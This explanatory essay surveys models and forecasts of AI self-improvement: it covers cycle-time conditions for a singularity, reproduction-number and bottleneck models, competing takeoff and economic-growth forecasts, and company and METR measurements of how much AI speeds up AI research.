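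Shortening the cycle to a tenth of a year, with each cycle adding a tenth of A², does not produce a singularity either. After half a year, when the smooth curve reaches infinity, A is only 8.2. By the end of the year it is about 1.1 million, compared with 6 for the one-year cycle. So the length of the cycle can have an enormous effect on A even when A never reaches infinity.

### Two conditions for a singularity

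Ord proves that growth in steps has a singularity only if capability grows without bound and the cycle times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time.

The first condition, that all the cycles together take a finite time, requires cycle times to fall towards zero fast enough. If the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand cycles take 7.5 years, a million take 14.4, and the total has no limit. If the second cycle takes a quarter of a year, the third a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth and so on, all the cycles together take about 1.64 years. The second condition, that the total gain has no limit, is much easier to meet. Adding the same amount in every cycle is enough, and so are shrinking gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

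Ord uses two deliberately extreme cases to show that doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Both cases start with A at 1 and a first cycle of one year.

- In the first case, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after just over two years it is a number with 620 digits. There is no singularity.
- In the second case, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. There is a singularity after about 101 years, but after fifty years A has only reached about 70.

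Anyone living through these two histories would say the explosion happened in the first. So whether a model has a singularity is a poor guide to how dramatic its growth is, at least over any period people would plan for.

### Machines that speed up their own design

In the toy model from the first section, each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next doubling. This model meets both conditions, so it has a singularity even when progress comes in steps.

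Solomonoff's original argument, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was more cautious than this retelling. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that the pace of this decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once machines had doubled that community, costs would halve every two years. The timing depends on how much is spent on machines. If yearly spending could at first buy the equivalent of the whole human community, his equations reach infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending they take 11 years, and with a hundredth over 21. Solomonoff warned that infinities like these usually mean the equations have broken down, and expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. He also noted that costs had kept falling only because engineers moved to radically new technologies,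 from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

His equations contain no cycle time. If one is added, the model works only if every part of the cycle speeds up along with the chips, including the construction of chip factories. Faster designers would not shorten some steps in that construction, such as waiting for concrete to set.

However, the chips do not have to improve exponentially. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) modelled computers producing knowledge that made computers faster. Growth was exponential when speed rose in proportion to knowledge, but he was surprised to find a singularity when speed rose with the square of knowledge. Ord restates this in terms of generations of machines. If the tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first, cycle times shrink too slowly for a singularity, but if it is a hundred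 times as fast, they shrink quickly enough.

Moravec later looked for growth between these two cases. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003), one of the equations is

dx/dt = x(1 + log x)

The growth rate in this equation rises forever but never reaches infinity at a finite date. At high levels, the level has to be roughly squared, say from a million to a trillion, for the growth rate to double, whereas on a hyperbola with B of 1 the level only has to double. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred equations of this kind because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. If feedback is instant, only a narrow range of equations has a growth rate that rises forever without reaching infinity at a finite date, but all superexponential growth has this property when the cycle time is fixed.

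### How delay limits amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, keeps a smooth equation but makes today's research depend on how good AI was one cycle ago. Borrowing from the study of epidemics, he defines a reproduction number, written N here:

N = feedback / difficulty

Suppose AI becomes 1% better. Feedback is the percentage by which this raises research productivity one cycle later, and difficulty is the percentage by which it lowers productivity by making the next improvement harder to find. In the software model with fixed compute, these are λ and β, so N equals r. Burtsev also allows for gains that never reach the successor because they fail testing or wait for human review. If half the gains are lost, N is half of r.

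When N is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. But it can grow at most N-fold per cycle, so for a cycle time of T years

fastest rate of amplification = ln(N) / T

The table shows the most that a small lead can multiply in a year.

| N | 12-month cycle | 6-month cycle | 1-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4,096 |

More staff or more chips can bring a company closer to this maximum, but they raise it only if they shorten the cycle or increase N. Extra staff or chips can still make progress fast when N is below 1, and a company whose N is just above 1 may seem to be speeding up in the ordinary way. Burtsev therefore thinks a steep benchmark curve is weak evidence of whether AI progress has become self-reinforcing.

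The cap applies to how fast a small lead grows, and total progress can be faster. Burtsev simulates several cases with a six-month cycle. He puts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence at a chosen set of tasks, at 50% of the way to the limit of current methods and superintelligence at 80%.

| Highest N reached | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
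| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. The 24-year figure comes from surveys of experts, and Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to produce different kinds of growth. In one row, feedback shortens the gap between AGI and superintelligence by 19 years, even though N never gets near 1. In the fastest case, the gap is shorter than a single cycle because the previous cycle's gains were so large. The length of a cycle limits how often improvements compound, but not how large the gains from one cycle can be, as when a single step took A from 1,806 to over three million.

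In every case N eventually falls below 1, because research gets harder without bound as AI approaches the limit of what current methods allow. A new method could raise that limit and start another burst.

Short cycles also matter less if laboratories keep their discoveries to themselves. In another set of simulations, secretive laboratories with a cycle of 0.3 years take 6.1 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. Laboratories that share their results take 2.8 years, although their cycle lasts 0.5 years and each has an N below 1. An improvement at one laboratory raises productivity at the others, which later make discoveries that help the first.

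### Long cycles and short ones

This debate has very little data on how long research cycles take in practice. Ord gives only orders of magnitude: decades to replace the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips, months to design a better pretraining process, and seconds for an AI system to rewrite its own scaffold (the prompts and tools that surround the model). Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, should take somewhere between seconds and months. Burtsev's cycles of 0.3 to 1 year are also assumptions.

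A company cannot simply choose the shortest cycle, because short cycles improve only a small part of the system. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to make some progress and then run out of useful changes, since the model inside stays the same. To make further progress, the company would have to train a better model, and that cycle takes months. Changes that make a model cheaper to run may be the most important exception, because they can supply more AI researchers without a new training run.

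Better algorithms can shorten training as well. If each new system halved the time needed to train the next, cycle times would meet the first condition for a singularity. Ord thinks training time would reach some minimum first. Training times may also stay long for commercial reasons, since a company that can train the same model in half the time may prefer to spend the full time on a better one.

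Adding researchers does not remove the minimum time a research cycle takes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Its productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many engineers join today, because they have to make changes, test them and then make further changes based on the results. Training runs have the same problem, since many of their calculations need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment.

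The research production function leaves this out, so Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort is useful at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work can raise the ceiling. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, an r above 1 still produces an explosion. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology, the explosion is slower. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

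### Capability on different scales

Whether capability is accelerating also depends on how one measures it, as the example of chess ratings showed. If successive AI systems score 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, growth is superexponential. The base-10 logarithms of these scores are 0.3, 0.8, 1.6, 3.3 and 6.5, which roughly double each time, so on that scale the same systems show close to exponential growth. Taking logarithms again gives nearly a straight line.

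Ord shows that a singularity does not depend on the scale in this way, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. But almost nobody expects to see a singularity in reality, and the acceleration that forecasters hope to detect can disappear when they change the scale.

Even a singularity can come from the choice of scale if one measure has a maximum and the other does not. A system that fails once in 100 tasks succeeds 99% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 succeeds 99.9% of the time. If it stops failing altogether, the number of tasks between failures becomes infinite, but the success rate only reaches 100%. Ord thinks this could happen with the time horizon, a popular measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes half the time. A system with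 an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at one kind of computer work, but it could still be bad at learning from few examples or at having original ideas.

### Very fast growth without a singularity

Suppose each research cycle doubles capability, the first takes six months, and each one after that is 10% shorter than the last. Infinitely many cycles then fit into 60 months, so capability goes to infinity by that time. If cycles can't be shorter than one month, growth is the same for the first 50 months, when capability rises about 131,000-fold, so nobody could tell from the data in that period whether the minimum exists. With the minimum, capability rises about another thousandfold in the next ten months and continues to double every month after that.

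Ord considers a path like this quite plausible. Progress would start out exponential at the speed of human research and accelerate as machines shortened the cycle. Once the cycle could not get any shorter, progress would be exponential again, but much faster, and it would level off as AI approached some limit. That limit could be well below the best possible intelligence, for example because the training data lacks information about many subjects.

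Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of an approaching singularity. If capability grew 10% in the first month and the monthly growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, capability would never become infinite. By Ord's formula, it would still rise about 1,300-fold in the first year. Progress can also be hard to manage without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and had no other effect, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

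A forecast that assumes instant feedback is reasonable while capability takes much longer to double than an improvement takes to feed back into research. In Chan and colleagues' example from the first section, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. If a research cycle takes three months, then from the third doubling onwards the calculation includes help from systems that do not exist yet. The later doublings could still happen, but probably not on that schedule.

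Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their cycle times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. Cycle times are measured in days, so reporting them doesn't require choosing a scale for capability.

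## Why forecasts disagree

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that AI systems would probably overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Both could be right, because AI could take over AI research and still do only a small part of the work in the rest of the economy.

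Some forecasts are about when AI will do AI research, others about how fast AI will improve after that, and others about economic output. Two people can agree on the date and still disagree completely about how fast AI will then improve or how much economic output will grow.

### When AI takes over research

In the AI Futures Project's model, AI first learns to do all the coding and then acquires research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments are worth running. The coding milestone, the Automated Coder, comes when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, comes when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

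The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up from AI before that point. A few months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

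The main reason for the last change was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and his co-authors convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

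The estimate was also unlikely under the group's own model. Even the version with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate, and the median date in those runs was February 2027. This is a reasonable way to update a model that is roughly right. If the model left something out, though, the remaining runs may match for the wrong reason, and their dates would then be unreliable. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the dates moved later.

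Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They agree fairly well, but several rely on Anthropic's figures about its own work, so they are not independent checks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks the group has updated in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### What happens after that

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) set the pattern for many later models. Davidson measured progress in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency. In his model, AI can do more tasks as companies train it with more effective compute. He guessed that training an AI to do every cognitive task would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do a fifth of them. His median estimate for the time between those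 two points was about three years. Effective compute would have to grow about 21-fold a year to increase that much in three years. In the model, this growth comes from rising investment and from AI doing more of the research on chips and software.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from a later point, when AI can already do all AI research, and estimate how much progress could come from better software alone. Their model has four uncertain inputs: the initial speed-up from automation, r, how much researchers duplicate each other's work, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They run the model with many random combinations of values and count how often each outcome occurs. Forethought summarises the result as about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year,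 and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

A "year of progress" here includes the gains that normally come from extra compute, even though the gains in the model come only from software. Progress would be even faster if companies also kept buying chips.

The model's weakest input is its estimate of the limit on software, which came from asking various people how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, its author accepts that the real uncertainty is much wider than in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range should also make some explosions end sooner, so the 60% and 20% figures need not move in the same direction. Both authors call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific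 numbers.

The AI Futures Project expects the later stages to go quickly too. Its members give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the METR report covers the automation of AI research and contains no evidence about the step after that. An AI system could be very good at improving training methods and still lack the data it needs to become a good lawyer or plant manager. This objection seems right, and someone who expected progress to stall at that stage has no reason to change their mind just because AI research is speeding up.

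### How much the economy grows

Acemoglu reached his 0.66% by multiplying three estimates: the share of work in the American economy that AI could affect, weighted by wages (about a fifth), the share of that work for which companies would find AI worth using within ten years (about 23%), and the reduction in the total cost of those tasks (about 14%).

0.2 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

Acemoglu estimates that even if companies used AI for everything it could affect, the economic gain would be under 3% in ten years. His estimate is low mainly because he assumes that AI helps people with part of their work and produces modest savings. He also left out the possibility that AI transforms science, which he thought unlikely to matter much within the decade.

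Erdil and Besiroglu start from the opposite assumption in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. If $15,000 of hardware could do the work of an average American worker, an economy that invested at least a fifth of its output would grow more than 30% a year. This growth would require no further advances in technology, because the economy could keep building more of the hardware. If the hardware cost $50,000, their formula implies that the economy would have to invest about 46% of its output to grow that fast. The $15,000 figure is based on chip prices and an estimate of how much computation the brain does, so it assumes software as efficient as the brain.

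These calculations use similar economics and differ mainly in whether they assume that AI will do a few per cent of human work somewhat more cheaply or all of it.

*GATE* (2025), a model by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, covers the transition between those two situations. AI takes over more tasks as effective compute rises, output grows, and investors decide how much of it to spend on chips and research. The model therefore determines how fast compute grows, whereas Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed. Building very quickly costs extra, which slows the boom. With the default settings, growth still becomes explosive while people do some of the tasks. However, the model's investors correctly foresee the payoff from AI, which real investors may not.

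Most economists, including the experts in the survey Davidson cited in 2021, expect much less growth. Growth also stays modest when Jones and Tonetti simulate automation continuing at its historical pace.

| Forecast | What it is about | How AI replaces labour | Compute | r | Main limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Capability | Task by task | Grows with investment and better chips | Above 1 for software, higher for chips | Tasks AI cannot do yet | Median of about 3 years from a fifth to all cognitive tasks |
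| Davidson and Houlden | Software | All AI research at once | Fixed | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | Limit on software efficiency, duplicated work | About 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in under 1 |
| *GATE* | Output | Task by task | Investors choose | Users can change it | Remaining tasks, cost of building quickly | Explosive growth with default settings |
| Lifland and colleagues | Capability | Coding, then research taste | Grows | Varies between runs | Experiment compute, human judgement | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |
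| Acemoglu | Output | A small share of work, at lower cost | Not included | No research loop | Share of work worth automating | Productivity up by at most 0.66% in ten years |

### Changing one assumption at a time

The forecasts differ in too many ways for the table to show which differences matter most, but a small model can show this. Suppose that human researchers double software efficiency every six months, and that λ is 0.5. AI then suddenly automates 90% of research tasks. All the researchers move to the remaining 10%, which get ten times as much labour as before, and there are enough AI workers to match that on the automated tasks. Research then goes 10^λ = √10 ≈ 3.2 times as fast, so the first doubling takes 1.9 months.

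In the baseline, r is 1.2, compute is fixed, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1. Each of the other rows changes one assumption. In the last row, the same AI workforce is available from the start, but the share of tasks it can do rises evenly from zero to 90% over five years.

| Change from the baseline | Rise in software efficiency after one year | Years until it is 1,000 times higher | Years until it is a million times higher |
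|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114-fold | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| r is 0.8 | 26-fold | 3.1 | 13 |
| σ is 0.5 | 44-fold | 3.3 | 55 |
| Compute grows 3.3-fold a year | 630-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Automation takes five years | 4-fold | 4.1 | 5.5 |

The speed of automation matters most for the first year and for the first thousandfold gain in software efficiency. With gradual automation, efficiency rises fourfold in the first year, the same rate as before. For a millionfold gain, σ matters most, because the last tenth of the work, which people still do, limits effective research labour to 100 times its original level while research keeps getting harder.

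The value of r matters less at first than the debate about it suggests. At the old pace, a 114-fold gain would have taken 3.4 years and a 26-fold gain 2.4 years. Either would be remarkable progress for one year, and most of it comes from the initial jump in research labour. This is also why Davidson and Houlden can put a 60% chance on a large compression of progress even though much of their range for r is below 1.

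The effect of each assumption also depends on the others. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a millionfold gain with r at 0.8 takes about four years instead of 13. With σ at 0.5, the same growth in compute shortens a 55-year wait by less than half a year, because progress is limited by tasks that still need people and extra AI workers cannot do them. But if AI could also do the last tenth of tasks, a millionfold gain would take about two years whatever the value of σ. Forecasters who agree on every measured quantity can therefore differ by half a century over whether a few tasks will resist automation.

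The model leaves out the chips that experiments need, the length of research cycles and any limit on software, so its dates are too early. A shortage of chips would slow progress in much the same way as the tasks that still need humans. Research cycles of several months would mostly affect the fast cases, which have doublings every month or two.

In the gradual case, software efficiency has risen nearly 50,000-fold by the time AI does 90% of the research, so most of the doublings in the millionfold gain have already happened. A forecaster who starts counting at full automation would miss those doublings, and could describe the same history as a brief final burst after several years of unusually fast progress.

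### Weak links and straight lines

Some forecasters expect the tasks that still need humans to hold AI back. Optimists usually answer that AI will take over those tasks too. The AI Futures Project models the automated share of coding with an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, because a curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would always leave some important coding tasks that humans do better, which the group considers unrealistic. The group may well be right about coding, where a computer can check much of the work. But the model assumes that AI will eventually match humans at every important coding task, so its results cannot be evidence that this will happen.

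Research also needs compute, and METR (2026) makes a less extreme assumption about it. It describes its treatment of labour and compute as similar to a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. With that function, a shortage of chips slows progress but does not cap it.

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many arguments against explosive growth lack estimates of how much growth a bottleneck would allow. This was a fair criticism in 2023. Jones and Tonetti have since provided estimates, and the dispute is now about how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks.

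Sceptics, in turn, object that optimists extend a recent trend without knowing what caused it. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli therefore thinks it very likely that Anthropic's experiment compute has grown faster than before, and that this explains roughly as much of the acceleration as AI labour does. In one model he cites, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Estimates of r that left out compute had the same problem. If Tadepalli is right, the speed-up due to AI is well below 1.7, and filtering the AI Futures model for runs that match 1.7 selects the wrong ones. But nobody outside Anthropic has the figures to check how fast its experiment compute grew.

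In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the computer scientist and author Ramez Naam compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how AI companies use AI in their own work. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, AI can complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmark scores are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI, and he finds that the gap is widening.

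Part of the gap depends on whose working time is used as the baseline. METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam says an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. Applying the full factor of ten would leave only about a threefold gap at OpenAI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a similar figure for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, where time horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. On software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, they are around 20 times longer than on METR's. Together, these figures imply that time horizons are 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the randomly chosen ones, though people call both software tasks. A forecast based on only one kind could be accurate for that kind but misleading about AI research,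 which includes both.

Sceptics also have to explain why so many past forecasts were too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders. This is a good reason not to trust a forecast merely because it sounds cautious. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because the predictions were about AI capability, not about what happens once AI does all the research.

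### Same scenario, different clocks

Assessments from a single group can seem to contradict each other when they measure different things. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and by July the figure was nearer 75%. In November the same group wrote that reality was five months ahead of the scenario. The percentages combine many numerical predictions, while the November comparison covers only how much AI speeds up AI research and rests on METR's estimate for one company. AI could therefore be behind the scenario on most measures and ahead on that one.

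Dates for economic growth are even harder to compare with dates for research automation. Roodman's 2047 is the year in which a curve fitted to world output reaches infinity, whereas the AI Futures Project's 2027 is the year in which a company might prefer AI researchers to human ones. Both dates could be right if AI research were fully automated in 2027 and explosive growth came twenty years later.

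## What measurements of AI development show so far

If AI progress were sustaining itself, each improvement would speed up the search for the next, even at a company that had stopped adding chips and staff. No leading company has stopped buying chips or hiring, so nobody can observe this directly. Fast progress alone is poor evidence because more compute can produce it. A high share of automated work is also poor evidence, because a few tasks that still need people can delay all the others. The evidence has to show that AI caused a rise in the rate of progress that extra compute or staff cannot explain. Burtsev would also want to see this rise over several generations of models, with estimates of how much each generation raised research productivity and how much harder the next improvement became.

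### Fifteen per cent per point

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research. This strength is the product of three elasticities: the response of algorithms to research effort (r), the response of AI capability to better algorithms, and the response of research effort to AI capability. Research effort includes people, AI labour and compute for experiments. If the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

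One paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each doubling of training compute was associated with an increase of about 4.5 ECI points. The paper assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, and it sets r at 1.

Suppose researchers make algorithms 1% more efficient, which raises the score by 0.065 points. With r at 1, research effort must also rise 1% for the next improvement to come at the same pace. To sustain that pace, a one-point gain in the score must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. One point is the gap between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

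The estimate of the actual figure starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff had by then reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which is 9% a point, compounded. Research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points to meet the threshold.

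The comparison could easily come out the other way. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Rise in research effort needed per point | Estimated rise per point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| r is 0.5 | 31% | 9% |
| r is 2 | 8% | 9% |
| The real gain was twofold | 15% | 4% |
| Staff supply a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

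The survey answers probably overstate the gain, and a company whose staff work four times as fast does not have four times the research effort, because its experiments still need chips. Correcting for either would lower the 9%. But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI went from barely helping to helping a lot, so the latest points probably added more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising for that reason. A smaller problem is that the staff were rating Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the lead of Opus 4.8.

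In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That reading seems right. The calculation is most useful for showing the need to measure how much more research a company gets done when it switches to a slightly better model.

Spending data could give a second estimate of how much one more ECI point raises research effort. Older research implies that an extra point is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more compute for running AI researchers. If companies spend sensibly, research effort then rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. For research effort to rise by 15%, that share would have to be at least half. Nobody outside the companies knows the share. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish it, and suggest a randomised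 trial that gives some researchers a better model than others.

### Better at optimising, or better at everything

The feedback loop in which AI improves AI depends only on how good AI is at that task. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI's broader capabilities may not accelerate with the loop if better algorithms improve them less and less, for instance because nobody has the right training data.

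Even within AI research, AI may speed up some processes more than others. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, and AI is good at optimising only a process that takes up half of that time. However much AI speeds up that process, the run still takes at least 50 hours, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of these gains depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. METR tested agents on a harder target by letting them spend increasing amounts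 of money on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people had already optimised. The agents found cheap improvements but stalled after a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding more at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Both results make sense if agents are extremely good at making easy improvements and much worse at finding new ones.

Judgement about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, asked Claude to suggest a next step based on the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude compare the suggestion with what the person did. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best evidence for acceleration. In 127 other cases, however, where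 the person's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Claude is improving at this, but the 64% comes from cases chosen because the researcher had gone wrong, so it does not mean that Claude usually has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

### What the companies count

Most of the companies' own figures describe how much work AI does, and they have risen very fast.

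| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2 to 4 hours that agents complete alone | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October 2026 |
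| OpenAI research tasks of 4 to 8 hours that agents complete alone | 13% in March 2026 | 35% in October 2026 |

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. It has also found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck.

Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, according to an index that the company introduced in September and built from internal documents and Slack messages. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work and does none of it fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company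 acknowledges there is no standard method for measuring this and that AI systems may be poor judges of work that AI produced.

Even if the 26% figure were accurate, it would be weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research. Unlimited AI labour on 26% of tasks would raise effective research labour at most 1.8-fold, according to the bottleneck formula from an earlier section with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. AI also helps people with the other 74% of tasks, so the total effect could be larger, but the index doesn't measure it.

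OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Agents often still need that direction. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, reports that without help they failed at nearly two thirds of tasks lasting four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more research activity does not prove that science is progressing faster.

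Staff estimates of how much faster they work come closer to the missing number, but they are hard to believe. The fourfold gain in the calibration was the median answer from 130 Anthropic researchers in March 2026. By October, staff who used the best internal model put their gain at around twelvefold, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. If research effort had really doubled between those two models, the loop would be above the threshold unless the newer model scored more than about 4.5 ECI points higher. But METR treats these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and the whole company does not speed up as much as individual employees do.

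OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents can do the work of the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The trade is hypothetical, but people may think harder about losing colleagues than about picking a productivity multiplier.

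### Has progress sped up?

The best score on Epoch AI's public index rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This is the only acceleration the index shows, and AI systems doing research probably did not cause it, because Claude still wrote almost none of Anthropic's merged code at the time. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, no more than one would expect if AI were not speeding up its own development. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, and if algorithms also improve threefold a year, the calibration implies a rise of about 17 points a year. Ramez Naam looked at similar data in September 2026 and asked where the "intelligence explosion" was.

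The acceleration may have been in models that the public had not seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. That reading is much harder to support when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Estimates of the company's acceleration rose from at least 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold and then 1.9-fold within about six weeks, and the last increase came from including newer internal models.

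The 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which also supplied the estimate behind the AI Futures Project's latest dates. METR compared scores since October 2025 with the earlier trend, using Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other sources of error. *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation, explains that Anthropic added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

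Anthropic had previously found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

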